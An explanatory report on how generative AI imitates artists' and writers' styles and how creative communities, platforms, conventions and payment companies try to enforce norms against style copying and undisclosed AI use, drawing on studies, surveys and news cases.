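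When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, meaning they trained it further to adjust its internal numbers. Style models that imitate an illustrator are made in a similar way. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the machine's passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrower one for quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports on a similar comparison, in which experts chose the human passage 83% of the time before fine-tuning and the AI passage 62% of the time afterwards. Lay readers preferred the AI even before fine-tuning.

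Fine-tuning ChatGPT and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that this is 99.7% less than a professional writer would typically earn, but the estimate leaves out the work of turning raw output into a publishable book. They tested short passages, so their results don't show that a model could keep up an author's style for a whole novel. They used models from 2025, though, and newer ones are stronger.

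At this price, copying is worthwhile for many more people. Few readers would pay a professional thousands of dollars for a story in a favourite author's style, but quite a few might spend $81. Enforcement has not become correspondingly easier. If confronting one imitator takes an hour, an author with 100 imitators would need more than two working weeks to confront them all.

A community also cannot rely on software to find imitators. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from models that had only been given instructions, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

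After learning they had preferred AI passages, many of the expert writers began to say that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it. Tattooers already made a similar argument when they justified copying paintings by the handwork involved. A norm based on this idea would regulate how people make a work, whatever style it is in.

### Can software recognise a style?

A French chef could say that colleagues knew his style and would recognise a copy. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tried to make software recognise painters' styles. They define a style as a set of elements that often appear together across an artist's work. They reason that a painter has a distinctive style if a program can look at a group of pictures and name the painter.

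The tool ArtSavant draws on about 91,000 paintings from the online collection WikiArt, by 372 artists with at least 100 paintings each. The first of its two parts, DeepMatch, uses CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers. A small classifier then learns from 80% of the pictures which numbers go with which artist. It named the right artist for 72.8% of the remaining pictures.

DeepMatch then attributes a group of pictures to an artist only if it matches at least half of them to that artist. It recognised 89.3% of the 372 artists this way. The styles of the rest are too similar to those of other artists. Palma il Giovane's style, for example, differs only slightly from that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

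DeepMatch doesn't show why it matches a picture to an artist, so the second part, TagMatch, labels each picture with descriptions such as "broad brushwork" or "simple colors". Many artists share any one label, so the program searches for combinations that only one artist uses. It named the right artist 61.6% of the time, and the right artist was among its top five guesses 82.5% of the time. It is less accurate than DeepMatch, but an artist or judge can check the labels behind each match.

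The researchers then typed the artists' names into three popular image generators and ran the images through ArtSavant. They found possible style copying for 20.2% of the artists. That figure is out of date because it describes models available in early 2024, and the researchers expected copying to become more common as models improved. They also tested only simple prompts, not style models. Prompting and fine-tuning gave opposite results in the fiction experiment, so the test probably understates what a determined imitator can do. The 372 artists are prolific painters, many of them famous, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk for a working illustrator.

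An accusation of copying often starts from a single picture, but the software is least accurate on single pictures. DeepMatch got more than a quarter of them wrong, although it had only 372 artists to choose from and all the pictures were genuine. It would probably do worse among thousands of living illustrators, many of whom paint dragons in much the same way. A community that relied on it for single pictures would accuse many innocent people. The software would be more reliable for judging a seller's whole catalogue.

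Individual pictures also seldom match an original closely enough to expose an imitator. Moayeri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 Van Gogh works. The great majority of the results were far from duplicates, yet elements of his style kept appearing. When Rogan accused Mencia of stealing jokes, he could play two versions of a joke side by side, but an illustrator would often have only a general resemblance to show.

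### Could the picture exist without the artist?

Two painters can arrive at similar styles separately, so resemblance doesn't prove that one depended on the other. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) instead propose testing whether the model could have produced the output without a particular work in its training material. If it could not, they would treat the output as infringing that work, even if the two look quite different.

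One formal account of generative AI represents each work as a point in a space whose dimensions are features of the work. It treats a model as a rule that takes a collection of works and gives everything the model can generate from them. It assumes that the model can reproduce the works it was trained on, that training it on more works never removes a possible output, and that training it on its own outputs adds no new ones. One simple rule blends works, so the model can generate any point between them.

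In an invented example, four paintings score 1, 2, 4 and 10 on a single feature, looseness of brushwork. A model that blends them can produce anything from 1 to 10. Without the painting at 10, it could go no higher than 4, and without the one at 1, it could go no lower than 2. The test permits only outputs that would still be possible whichever single painting was missing. Here, those are the outputs between 2 and 4, or 22% of the model's range. Adding a painting that scores 9 would widen the permitted part to between 2 and 9, or 78% of the range. Adding one at 3 would change nothing, because the test already permitted that output.

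Liang and Lu prove that the long-run effect of the test depends on how often artists make something very unusual. If extreme works are exceedingly rare (a light-tailed distribution), each one eventually has close neighbours, so the permitted share of outputs approaches 100% and the test puts practically no limit on AI. If they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some may remain far from all others, and the test can keep forbidding a substantial share of outputs however large the collection grows.

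Which case describes art is an open question. The two economists cite research showing that film revenues, citations of academic papers and attention to artworks are heavy-tailed. But these are measures of success, and a popular painting isn't necessarily unusual.

The test is also hard to apply to style because it removes only one work at a time. A model would probably lose little if one of Rutkowski's dragons were missing, since it could learn his style from the others. Suppose that, in the example, one artist had painted the pictures at 9 and 10 and everyone else had painted one each. Removing either of his pictures would make little difference, but without both the model could go no higher than 4, and the permitted share would fall back to 22%. To protect a style, the test would have to remove all of an artist's work at once.

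Even then, imitations could defeat the test. Liang and Lu show that adding a previously forbidden output to the collection always enlarges what the test permits. The painting at 9 might be an AI imitation of the one at 10. If a developer trained a model on it, the model would no longer need the original to paint that loosely. The more imitations of Rutkowski there are online, the harder it becomes to show that a model depends on his own paintings.

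Artists also have no practical way to run the test, which would require retraining a model without their work. Comedians ask whether the accused had a chance to hear the joke, which is easier to answer. Shaffir said he had seen Mencia watching him tell it. An artist whose name appears in LAION's captions can show the same kind of access, but access alone doesn't show that a particular picture came from the artist's work.

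### Cartoons with other people's signatures

In October 2026 the journalist Andrew Deck reported for Nieman Lab that ChatGPT was putting real cartoonists' signatures on imitations of *New Yorker* cartoons. He counted more than 15 cartoonists whose signatures had been used, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists' Styles* (2026). Some of the images came from online forums. In Deck's own tests, ChatGPT also produced the signature of Saul Steinberg, among others, whose Manhattan cover the *Moscow on the Hudson* poster had copied.

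Someone used ChatGPT to make a tribute cartoon of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry going to heaven, and it went viral with "BLOPER" in the corner. The cartoonist Brendan Loper learned of it when friends, relatives and fans asked whether he had drawn it, according to Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics*. Loper already knew that AI companies were training on his work, but he felt that the signature went further, saying, "I'm not a territorial person, but my name is my name."

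Graffiti writers would recognise this as a breach of their rule against using another writer's tag, and it is hard to think of a creative community that would defend it. But it is unclear whom cartoonists should punish. The person who made the tribute may never have heard of Loper or noticed the signature, and ChatGPT doesn't belong to a community that could shame it. That leaves OpenAI, which signed a licensing deal in 2024 with the *New Yorker*'s parent company, Condé Nast. According to The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker*, the deal did not allow OpenAI to train on the cartoons. The article also quotes OpenAI's response to Deck that the prompt "may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content", which shifts attention to whoever typed it.

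Loper calls his signature a "certificate of authenticity". Cartoons often circulate without the page they first appeared on, and the signature may be the only sign of who drew them. A false signature directs complaints to the wrong person. If the Parton cartoon had been a close copy of another artist's work, Loper would have been the obvious suspect.

Comedians have faced the same problem from a person hiding behind an invented performer. The A.V. Club describes "Tiffany Sloan", an AI-generated woman whose videos copied the comedian George Brett Olson's jokes, his movements and even the colour of his outfit. The videos also used other comedians' jokes. The account sent viewers to a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, and broke none of Meta's terms of service. By comedians' rules this is theft. But Olson could not talk privately with the person behind the account,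 and comedians cannot refuse to share a bill with a performer who never appears in a club.

### How much work have artists lost?

The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed illustrators for *AI and the Future of Illustration* (2026). Of the 549 who replied, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Of those who knew they had lost work and could estimate its value, over half put the past year's loss at £2,500 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more.

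The 46% covers work lost to AI of any kind, not only to style imitation, which the survey invitation mentions as one of several effects. An illustrator whose client generated a generic picture of a cat counts the same as one whose client generated a cat in her style. Respondents chose to take part, and the association said it would use the results in its campaigning. Illustrators who had lost work had more reason to reply, although the invitation also asked to hear from those whom AI had not affected. The association warns in its report that a weak economy and shrinking budgets are hurting illustrators too.

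In the survey, 36% of the illustrators also said clients had asked them to copy, alter or redraw AI-generated images. Such an image might already imitate another illustrator, so a professional may finish the imitation without knowing whose style it is. Clients had also pressed 31% to accept lower fees, which makes such jobs harder to turn down.

Losing jobs to AI does not always mean earning less. In a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58% of about 600 respondents had lost work to generative AI, but respondents reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The number of photographs on public view on members' websites fell by 46%, which the association thinks is most likely because members feared that AI companies would take them. Italian chefs who expected trouble also shared less.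 But removing photographs from public view also hides them from clients and colleagues.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied illustrators' behavior on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. Illustrators cut their uploads more if they drew characters, such as Pokémon, that attracted more AI-generated pictures. These illustrators also avoided the tags common on AI pictures and drew a wider range of characters. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory of why a client went elsewhere. But it measures competition over subjects, and a large number of AI-generated Pokémon pictures could push out an illustrator without imitating her style.

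Some people argue that AI is expanding creative work by giving more people professional-grade tools. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports some anecdotal support for both this view and the view that AI is displacing professionals. Adobe sells AI tools, so it has an interest in the more hopeful view. Some of the professionals Adobe interviewed check their own ideas against AI output and start again if the AI generates the same idea. Overall, the evidence strongly suggests that illustrators are losing work to AI, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from imitation of their styles.

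### Which conditions for norms become weaker?

In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that colleagues catch and punish a copyist, q is the chance that they punish someone innocent, v is the monthly value of good standing, and g is the gain from copying. Generative models affect these quantities in different ways.

| What AI changes | What norms need | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can imitate a style cheaply | Copyists who want something from the artist's colleagues | v is close to zero for outsiders, and copying pays for many more people |
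| Several parties contribute to one imitation, and some are anonymous | A person to confront | Lower p |
| The imitation matches no particular work | Evidence that colleagues will accept | Lower p, higher q |
| Pictures carry false signatures | Names that show who made what | Higher q, and a good name is worth less |
| Clients replace a commission with AI without telling anyone | A victim who knows what happened and whom to blame | Lower p |

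The first change does the most damage because outsiders with no reputation among artists to protect would copy even if they were sure to be caught. Better software for recognising styles would therefore not solve the problem by itself. But some people who use generators still need other artists' goodwill. An illustrator who secretly sells AI imitations of a colleague's style has as much to lose as a comic who steals jokes.

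## How do artists' communities police AI use among their own members?

Some of the most determined policing happens in China, where fans of anime, comics and games pay freelance illustrators to draw characters for birthday presents and social media avatars. These buyers are paying for a person's time and care as well as for a picture, and they expect artists to oppose AI in public. If they suspect an artist of secretly using it, they may challenge her to an AI duidu, a bet in which she draws a new picture live on camera and other members then vote on whether she used AI for the old one.

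For *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), Shen, Carrera and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part in these bets. The offence the participants described is undisclosed AI use, which can occur without imitating anyone's style and does not include imitating a colleague by hand.

### The four stages of a duidu

A duidu begins when someone suspects an artist of using AI. One accuser pointed to a braided necklace that stopped where it met the beads. Others noticed extra fingers, or a picture that didn't match the artist's earlier work. Most people with doubts keep quiet, partly because they fear the artist's fans. Disputes tend to escalate when the artist replies rudely. Either side may then propose the bet, and accused artists did so surprisingly often.

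In the second stage, the two sides agree on terms. Each usually stakes two to three times the price of one of the artist's commissions, though some stake only a public apology. The earliest duidus involved no money. Members added stakes because an accused artist could disappear, and because an innocent one deserved compensation. Since neither side trusts the other, both pay the money to an intermediary, a member who holds it until the vote. The intermediary also collects evidence, moderates the chat and counts the votes.

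Betting on an accusation makes it riskier for the accuser than the gossip comedians rely on. One accuser said that nobody believes a person who calls a picture AI but refuses to bet on it. The accused are also under pressure to bet, since many members treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. One accuser thought this was unfair because plenty of artists are socially anxious.

The third stage is the livestream. In seven cases the accuser chose the subject and revealed it only after the stream began, so the artist could not prepare an AI picture in advance. The subject usually resembles the disputed picture, so viewers can compare the two. In the strictest arrangement, one device shares the artist's screen while another films her hands, tablet and desk. Streams normally last two hours, but some have gone on overnight. Audiences have ranged from three or four people to several thousand.

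In the last stage, people vote on whether the artist used AI. Voters generally have to prove that they are recognised artists or experienced buyers, for example with a platform's certification or records of past payments. They look at how the artist drafts, chooses colours and handles difficult details, and whether she repeats odd mistakes from the disputed picture. In one case, the accuser and the artist had each staked 800 yuan. The intermediary announced that 252 of 287 voters (87.8%) believed the artist had used AI, and the accuser won.

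### How much does the vote prove?

That result shows strong agreement, but nobody independently established whether the artist had used AI. The voters had watched the same stream, and many had presumably read the same comments. In some duidus, the organisers muted viewers who disagreed.

The livestreamed drawing test works best on artists who cannot draw well. One participant said it easily weeds out anyone whose drawing is plainly worse than the AI's. But a skilled artist who used AI to save time can draw something comparable on camera and pass. A stand-in could also do the drawing. One accuser discovered that the person negotiating with her was a spokesperson for another artist, who lived near an art academy. At best, passing shows only that the artist could have drawn the picture, and an honest artist may fail for other reasons. One drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers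 mocked her. Some artists avoided correcting a line in case the correction looked suspicious. Another learned only after losing that finishing the drawing was not enough to win.

The interviews are limited evidence. Eleven of the 17 participants had been accusers and five had been intermediaries, including two who had been both. Only three had been accused. All 17 were women aged 18 to 32 from one community. None of their duidus had ended in a win for the artist. The accuser had won, somebody had called it off, or it was still going on. One participant guessed that only "ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves. Another thought this was because people rarely challenge an artist whose work has no visible problems. If she is right, these results could come from either a fair test or one biased towards accusers.

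Most participants defended the duidu as a deterrent, though they knew it could not settle every case. The stakes are probably too small to deter anyone by themselves. If an artist secretly sold 30 AI pictures at 500 yuan each, she would take in 15,000 yuan and risk a stake of 1,000 to 1,500. "The money is not the point, the point is that everyone knows," one intermediary said.

### What happens to the losers

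Other members blacklist artists who lose the bet and post public warnings about them, and buyers stop commissioning them. Members have also mass-reported losers to commission platforms until the platforms withdrew their certification. Some losers accept the result and give buyers partial refunds, while others deny everything or refuse to pay. Some have customers outside the community who never hear about the bet.

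These punishments apply to an account, and opening a new one is free. "If he can open one new account he can open five," said an artist who had lost a duidu. A comic known for stealing jokes cannot do this, because other comics know his face. Exposure still hurts established artists, who lose their followers and the higher rates that come with popularity, but it does little to newcomers with hardly any reputation to lose. Certification is harder to replace than an account. One participant called the review process at Mihuashi, a Chinese commission platform, "the civil-service exam of artists". A platform could make the punishment last longer by refusing to certify a known cheat again under another name, but it would have to verify its artists' identities.

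The community cannot easily control its intermediaries either. They have no formal qualifications, and participants described some who took bribes or a percentage of the stakes and one who ran off with the money. An artist who loses has nobody to appeal to, whereas the Fashion Originators' Guild let shops accused of selling copies appeal.

### Can people recognise AI pictures by eye?

Most duidus start with somebody looking at a finished picture, and people are not good at judging who made one. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test that a popular blog ran in late 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. They were right 60.6% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. They mistook 42% of the AI pictures for human work and 37% of the human pictures for AI. People who called themselves art experts scored 66.9%. The blogger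 had removed AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands, and image generators have improved since.

If community members judged as well as the average person in that test, and 10 of every 100 commissioned pictures were AI-made, they would flag about 6 of the AI pictures and 33 of the 90 human ones. About 85% of the artists they suspected would therefore be innocent. The deterrence condition implies that a rule deters few people when it punishes the innocent nearly as often as the guilty.

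Taste is also linked to these judgments. Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after Chen and colleagues allowed for differences between people and between pictures. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. The data cannot show whether people believed a picture was human-made because they liked it or liked it because they believed it was human-made. If liking comes first, members are more likely to suspect artists of using AI when they dislike their work.

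*Organic or Diffused* (2024), by Ha, Passananti and colleagues, tested how well 180 crowdworkers, more than 3,800 professional artists and 13 artists experienced in spotting AI images could tell those images from human art. The crowdworkers generally could not tell the difference, the professionals did much better, and the 13 experts did better still. But the experts often took a human artist's mistakes or weak technique as signs of AI. This habit would make beginners the easiest people to accuse, whereas comedians tend to go easy on theirs.

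Ha and colleagues also found that both people and software had little trouble identifying images from models trained to mimic particular artists. In the fiction experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning let AI writing evade detectors. Hive, a commercial detector, did not mistake any human artwork for AI, although people could fool it by subtly altering an AI image. These results are from early 2024, and software that performed well then may not recognise images from newer generators.

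Groups also misjudge whether work is AI-made. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post images, videos and audio clips and discuss whether they are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, examined 285 posts whose submitters already knew the answer. The group was right 72.3% of the time, but it called 55 of the 166 real items AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items. Over the year studied, it became more likely to call real items AI. The submitters may have picked unusually difficult examples. Duidu voters have an advantage over the forum because they watch somebody draw and often know a lot about drawing, but nobody has measured how often they are right.

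### People accused wrongly

In China, some accusations of AI use start with a platform's automated label. Since September 2025, platforms there have had to detect and label suspected AI content. Qian's *Prove You're Human* describes how Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, marked a commissioned picture by the illustrator Shuixing as possibly containing AI. She accepted a bet to clear her name and completed a full illustration on a livestream on 29 October 2025. Her accuser remained unconvinced but offered no further evidence, and the bet ended without a result. Qian suggests that Chinese illustrators are especially exposed to such accusations because art school entrance exams train students to produce consistent, standardised drawings, much as developers train AI.

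An accusation can do harm whatever the outcome. Shen and colleagues interviewed a woman who had faced online abuse after an accusation and whose duidu never took place. She reported the abuse to the police, who opened a case. Another participant worried about how many members are under 18. The community has ways to expose people but almost none to restore the reputation of someone it has wrongly accused.

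Publishing records of the drawing process does not always protect artists from accusations of using AI. Revoy draws by hand and shares time-lapse recordings of his work, but in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (2026) he collected dozens of comments that accuse him of using AI or assume that he did. He has posted his art online for more than 20 years and says AI companies trained on it without his consent. If their models learned his style from it, style imitation has also harmed him by making his own work look AI-generated.

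The author Jerry Falade lost a $2 million book deal in the summer of 2026 amid rumours that he had used AI, which he denies, according to Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026). He said it was hard to believe that all the agents and editors who had read the book would have missed any AI use. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites evidence that such accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and on newcomers who have yet to develop a recognisable style. Reilly found that accusations of joke theft also fell unevenly.

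### Will buyers pay more for human work?

The punishment for secretly using AI depends heavily on buyers, because artists lose little from exposure if their customers don't mind. Most people surveyed say they do. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. RTL.hu's *A művészek attól tartanak, hogy az AI lenyúlja a stílusukat* (2026) reports on a survey of 187 people by the Hungarian gallery ArtBridge. Two-thirds wanted only human-made art on their walls, and over 93% thought it unacceptable to imitate an artist's style with AI and sell the results. Such direct evidence about style is rare, but most of the respondents were women with degrees who already knew the gallery.

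People do not always spend as they say they will. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a market with 1,025 participants in which some people designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent and others bid real money to play them. In the first of their three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for games designed by people. Games by creative professionals also fetched less than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed each game did not detectably change this gap. However, the human designers had also used AI to write the code, and the buyers had no personal connection with them.

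On CGTrader, a marketplace for digital 3D models, about one in six models uploaded between June 2025 and May 2026 was AI-made, but these made up only 2.6% of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue, according to Rogelberg's *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (2026). The company's chief executive said buyers preferred the human-made models because they were better. If so, the preference may disappear as the AI-made ones improve. Music may be different, since ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that listeners enjoy AI-generated songs, and even prefer them, until they learn how they were made.

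The preference for human work is probably most secure where people are buying contact with an artist, as Chinese commissioners are. A game studio that needs fifty backgrounds has much less reason to care whether a person made them. The higher price for human work also tempts artists to cheat, because they can secretly use AI and charge that price for less work.

### ArtStation's change of mind

Gatekeepers can enforce a rule against people who don't care what other artists think. ArtStation, a site where illustrators show their portfolios to studios, long avoided this role. Its NoAI tag signals that an artist does not want her work used for AI training. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explained that the company would not apply the tag to every project automatically because it wanted artists to decide for themselves and did not want to "become a gatekeeper" that stifled AI research.

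ArtStation reversed that decision in September 2026, shortly after the 3D-software company KitBash bought the site from Epic Games. It now applies the tag to all new and existing projects unless the artist turns it off, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. It is also working with the internet company Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers, which collect pictures in bulk, though it admits it cannot stop them all. These measures target AI companies.

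ArtStation asks much less of its members. They may still post AI art, but anyone who sells a product containing AI material in its marketplace must label it "CreatedWithAI". According to ArtStation's *AI Filters*, the seller does this by ticking a box, so the label depends on the seller's honesty. The company has admitted that its labels and filters have not stopped AI images from crowding out other work. *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reports that some artists ask why the site doesn't simply ban AI art.

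### Bans by conventions, award bodies and publishers

San Diego Comic-Con banned AI art from its art show in January 2026. Its earlier rules had allowed AI pictures if they were labelled and not for sale, and the show's coordinator alone decided doubtful cases. After Tiana Oreglia, Karla Ortiz and other artists objected, the organisers changed the rules within 24 hours to exclude anything made "partially or wholly" with AI, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. An organiser told Oreglia that he had opposed AI art but could not change the policy until artists complained loudly.

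Conventions can punish people in ways that websites cannot. In September 2025, the organisers of Dragon Con, an American convention, had police escort out a vendor who was selling AI art. This is a hybrid of norms and law, like the Alamo Drafthouse cinemas' rule against texting. A seller who loses a convention table also cannot get it back by opening a new account, as a banned website user might.

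The music site Bandcamp announced in January 2026 that it would no longer allow music generated "wholly or in substantial part by AI", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). It is hard to decide what counts as a substantial part, since musicians also use AI for minor jobs such as cleaning up a recording. The Oscars have a narrower rule. Generative AI creations have been ineligible for the acting and writing prizes since 2026, but Axios reports that other uses of AI neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination.

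In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel after concerns that AI had helped to write it. Publishers have a financial reason to be careful, because American copyright protects only what humans create. According to Axios, the trade publication Deadline reported that Falade's deal fell apart because any doubt about AI might leave the book and its film adaptations without copyright protection. An unproven rumour may therefore be enough to end a deal.

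### Why these rules miss most style imitation

These rules mostly target hidden AI use or all AI use, not the separate wrong of imitating a particular person's style. An illustrator who copies Rutkowski's style by hand would pass a duidu and could show the result at Comic-Con. A hobbyist who labels pictures from a style model trained on Rutkowski's work meets ArtStation's labelling rule. But someone who uses AI to fill in a background in her own style breaks Comic-Con's rule, even though she has imitated nobody.

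Many artists may now use AI for part of their work. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Human End?*, interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, though a few dropped out. In 2022 many called AI images garbage or soulless collages. Some later began to use AI for reference pictures, backgrounds and rough sketches, but still did other parts themselves, such as faces or the final pass. Shen and colleagues found that members of the commission community disagreed about whether using AI for ideas or poses breaks their rule. However, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* cites a 2026 poll in which 85% of visual artists refused to use AI at all.

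A few rules mention style. Bandcamp's policy also forbids using AI to "impersonate other artists or styles", which is stricter than how most creative communities treat human imitators. Comic-Con's old rules required exhibitors who had asked an AI for work "in the style of" someone to say so in the description, similar to the credit that fan fiction writers and chefs demand. The ban on AI art replaced that requirement, so the art show now has no rule about whose style a picture imitates.

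Shops sometimes act on complaints about imitation even without such a rule. The Swedish poster seller Gallerix withdrew dozens of pictures after an illustrator and a Danish art platform complained of uncanny similarities, according to RTL.hu. The illustrator suspected the pictures were AI copies, while Gallerix said they came from an outside supplier. The complainants could point to particular pictures that looked alike, which artists often cannot do when someone imitates their general style.

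## Can artists' norms reach the people who build and share the models?

In the autumn of 2022 Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, trained a style model on 32 drawings by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles. He first came across her work while helping another Reddit user who was struggling to imitate it. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Kalu put the model online for anyone to use, and users could imitate her style by typing her name. He didn't share clients with Mengert or want a table at Comic-Con, so the punishments that illustrators use on one another would have had little effect on him.

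### Makers of style models

Baio (2022) interviewed both Mengert and Kalu for *Invasive Diffusion*. Mengert found the model invasive and said she would have refused if Kalu had asked. She could not have given permission for all the drawings anyway, because clients such as Disney own some of them. Seeing her name on the tool bothered her most. She thought the model picked up her colours and brush textures but missed the expressions and characters that get her hired.

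Kalu had argued on Reddit that any moral line between using Stable Diffusion and training it on one living artist was arbitrary. But when Baio told him how Mengert felt, he replied, "That's fair enough." Within two minutes, without being threatened, he had taken her name off the model and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. He kept the model online, though, and two days later he released another, trained on 40 pictures by the comic-book artist James Daly III. He seems to have treated Mengert's objection as her personal wish, not as a reason to ask the next artist first.

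Kalu also explained that he had used her name to avoid hiding whose work he had trained on. Fans and chefs expect that kind of credit, but this artist minded it more than anything else.

Rutkowski wanted more than a change of name. In 2022 he and other artists asked Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to remove their work from its models. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) reports that users referred to him 1.2 million times in 10 million prompts from Stable Diffusion's chat server.

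When Stability released Stable Diffusion 2 that November, typing Rutkowski's name no longer produced his style. Harrison Dupré, in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, treated the change as a response to the artists' complaints. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said it was a side effect of replacing OpenAI's CLIP, which the earlier version had used to connect words with pictures. The substitute was trained on LAION's data, which he said had far fewer artists and celebrities. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him telling users who missed them, "you'd need to fine-tune back in", and Fortune (2022) gives a similar explanation. Mostaque had a reason to deny that he had given in, because he was speaking to users who resented losing features, but if he was telling the truth, one of the artists' best-known successes against a developer was unintentional.

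A user called Lykon then trained a LoRA on Rutkowski's pictures and posted it on Civitai, explaining that Rutkowski's name had been one of the most popular in prompts. Harrison Dupré reports that Lykon promised to take the model down if Rutkowski asked. Rutkowski had already been objecting in the press for months. Under Lykon's rule, a public objection does not count, and an artist has to find and contact the maker of every model.

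An artist's objections can also lead to more imitation. The illustrator Sam Yang, who posts as SamDoesArts, objected in 2022 to a hobbyist's model of his style, and other users responded by making more such models. Civitai then emailed Yang to say that his style was now among the most copied on the site, and announced a contest called "Battle of the Sams!", in which Reddit users would vote for the best imitation and the winner would receive one of Yang's prints. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reproduces the email, which listed eight entries and offered to work with him on an official model. Civitai's staff later called it a "snarky retort" intended to further the conversation.

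Yang's complaint reached people who admired a good imitation, and it worked as an advertisement.

### Hosts and payment companies

Hosts can remove a style model even if its maker wants to keep it. Hugging Face disabled one model of Yang's style, *sd-concepts-library/sam-yang*, citing "explicit 'no consent' by artist". That goes further than copyright law clearly requires. But when somebody reported a different model of Yang's style, in a thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, someone replied that "Styles are not copyrighted" and accused Yang of selling near-copies of images from the Netflix series *Squid Game*.

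In a third case, Bwant reported in *Copyright infringement* that a user had trained a model on Bwant's art as part of a harassment campaign. A member of Hugging Face's staff invited the two to settle the matter themselves and asked for a formal copyright notice if they could not. The model's maker offered to remove it if there was "legitimate copyright infringement". The artist's lack of consent had been enough in Yang's case, but under this approach it does not decide the outcome. Artists cannot rely on a host's goodwill if its response varies from one complaint to the next.

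Civitai wrote fuller content rules in mid-2023 after users criticised it, but it went on hosting models of real people until its income was at risk. Gorwa and Veale had suggested that critics might influence such a site by making it hard for the site to take payments. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content. It also made models of real people harder to find and stopped creators earning money from them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

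This did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. LA Weekly reports that from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's virtual currency or start new memberships. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, said the processor did not want to support platforms that allowed explicit AI content. He preferred finding a specialist in high-risk payments to giving up that content.

The specialist payment companies had conditions too. On 22 May, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent. It said it had to finish within the week "to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, an American statute on non-consensual intimate images that President Trump had just signed.

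Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Its users had organised to save them, and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names that hid the models' purpose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), published in the same month as the ban, had found that Hugging Face had the stricter written policy. It quotes Hugging Face's rule against "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", whereas Civitai said only that it did not condone such models. The models moved to the site with the stricter rule because payment companies had put pressure on only Civitai. 404 Media later looked at Hugging Face's policy and found nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people.

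Civitai later regained ordinary card payments through Stripe on a separate version of the site called Civitai Green, and credited its moderation system with persuading Stripe.

A payment company's refusal to deal with a site is much like a comedian's refusal to share a bill. It worked better against Civitai because the site had few other ways of being paid and stood to lose money immediately. But the payment companies were worried about pornography and legal trouble, and the resulting ban covered models of real people, not models that imitate a style such as Rutkowski's. Artists would have to persuade those companies that imitating a style carries a similar risk, which is difficult while the law mostly allows it. The ban was also crude, since it covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford plays him, and models of Vladimir Putin that people might have used for satire.

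### Developers that need artists, and developers that don't

The developers that backed down fastest sold their products to illustrators. In 2022 the Japanese company Radius5 launched Mimic, which let artists upload their drawings and generate new pictures in their own styles. Illustrators said that people would use it to copy others, and on launch day some critics abused the five anime artists who had helped test it online. The chief executive asked the critics to stop. Hours later Radius5 froze the service because users were uploading other artists' work, which its terms forbade, as Nieman Lab reports. It also deleted the images, according to Automaton's *New AI image generating service in Japan stirs debate*.

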